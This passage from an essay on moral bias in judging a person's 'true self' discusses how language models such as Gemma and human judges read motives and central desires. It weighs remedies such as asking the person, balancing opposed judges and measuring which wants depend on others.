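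The researchers also asked Gemma to explain in its own words why an employee had reported colleagues or kept quiet. It mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass them in at most 1% of its answers, whereas people did so in 8.5% to 16.3% of theirs. When the researchers added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, Gemma mentioned such a wish in 55% to 93% of its answers. So a model may readily recognise a hostile motive when it has a reason to, but seldom suspect one unprompted. If the woman with the grudge never mentioned her sister to her assistant, it might not guess how much of her life the grudge explained.

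Finetuning, the further training that follows a model's initial training, may be one source of moral bias. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) examines the Knobe effect, which is people's tendency to judge a harmful side effect more intentional than a helpful one. Models showed little sign of it after initial training, but finetuning increased it in every model tested. This differs from reading in kind motives, but in both cases a moral verdict affects a judgement about someone's mind. Developers could test for the true-self bias directly by giving a model two accounts of a life that differ only in whether the desire at the centre is admirable, and checking whether it rates that desire as equally central in both.

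### Asking the person

Asking Nadia what is central to her would at least replace a stranger's values with her own, but it would not remove the tendency to see a true self as good. Lee and Feldman's participants rated how morally good and how morally bad true selves are, each on a scale from 0 to 100. On average, they gave their own true selves 82.8 for good and 15.0 for bad, and the average person's true self 71.8 for good and 27.2 for bad.

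People may therefore describe the self they would like to have. The man who desires men but thinks this is wrong would probably leave the desire out, even if it had shaped much of his life, and Nadia would leave out her singing. Asking the person protects well against other people's ideals, but it is a poor way to find desires that conflict with the person's own ideals.

### Using judges with opposed views

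Another remedy is to balance the judges. If we pool the liberals and conservatives in the table, liberal changes get an average rating of 5.92 and conservative ones 5.49. Most of this gap exists because there were more liberals. With equal numbers of liberal and conservative judges, the averages would be 5.84 and 5.76.

Balancing the judges works only for values on which people disagree. Nearly everyone thinks it is better to be a loving parent than a neglectful one, so no choice of judges would balance that bias. An average can also be fair between liberals and conservatives without being accurate about any individual. A man whose new faith has changed his whole life and a man who will lose interest within a month could both get an average rating of about 5.8. Disagreement among the judges is still a useful warning that they may be relying on their own values and that the assistant needs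 better evidence about the man they are judging.

Wu and Dreher's results suggest that having one model play all the judges, as a developer might do to save money, would add little variety. Changing a simulated judge's age by 15.7 years, the difference in average age between their two human groups, moved the models' ratings by at most 0.22 points and usually by less than 0.10. They varied age, gender and student status but not politics, so simulated liberals and conservatives might differ more.

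### Measuring dependence instead

The most promising remedy is for the assistant to ask the torn man which of his friendships, habits and plans he would give up if he no longer held his belief, and which he would give up if he no longer felt his desire, rather than asking about his true self. A desire can prove central by this test even if he is ashamed of it or the assistant's designers dislike it. The answers might also show that the belief and the desire are both central, which people easily overlook when they have to decide which side is the real him.

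Moral bias could still affect the answers. Strohminger and colleagues note that people regard moral traits as the most causally central part of a person's identity, so someone asked how their wants depend on one another may overestimate how much depends on their kindness. Observing what happens is safer than asking. If Nadia's brother recovered and no longer needed her, the assistant could see which of her other wants disappeared and compare that with her prediction.

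If a system needs outside judges, developers could hide what each desire is for. Knobe's example of the student already works this way, since nobody can favour subject A over subject B on moral grounds. Judges could read that a woman gave up C and D when she could no longer pursue A, but that losing B changed nothing else. They would then say whether A or B was more central. Whoever prepares the record could still slant it by choosing which events to include. A second group could judge the same record with the desires named, and any difference between the groups' answers would show how far the judges were reading in their own values.
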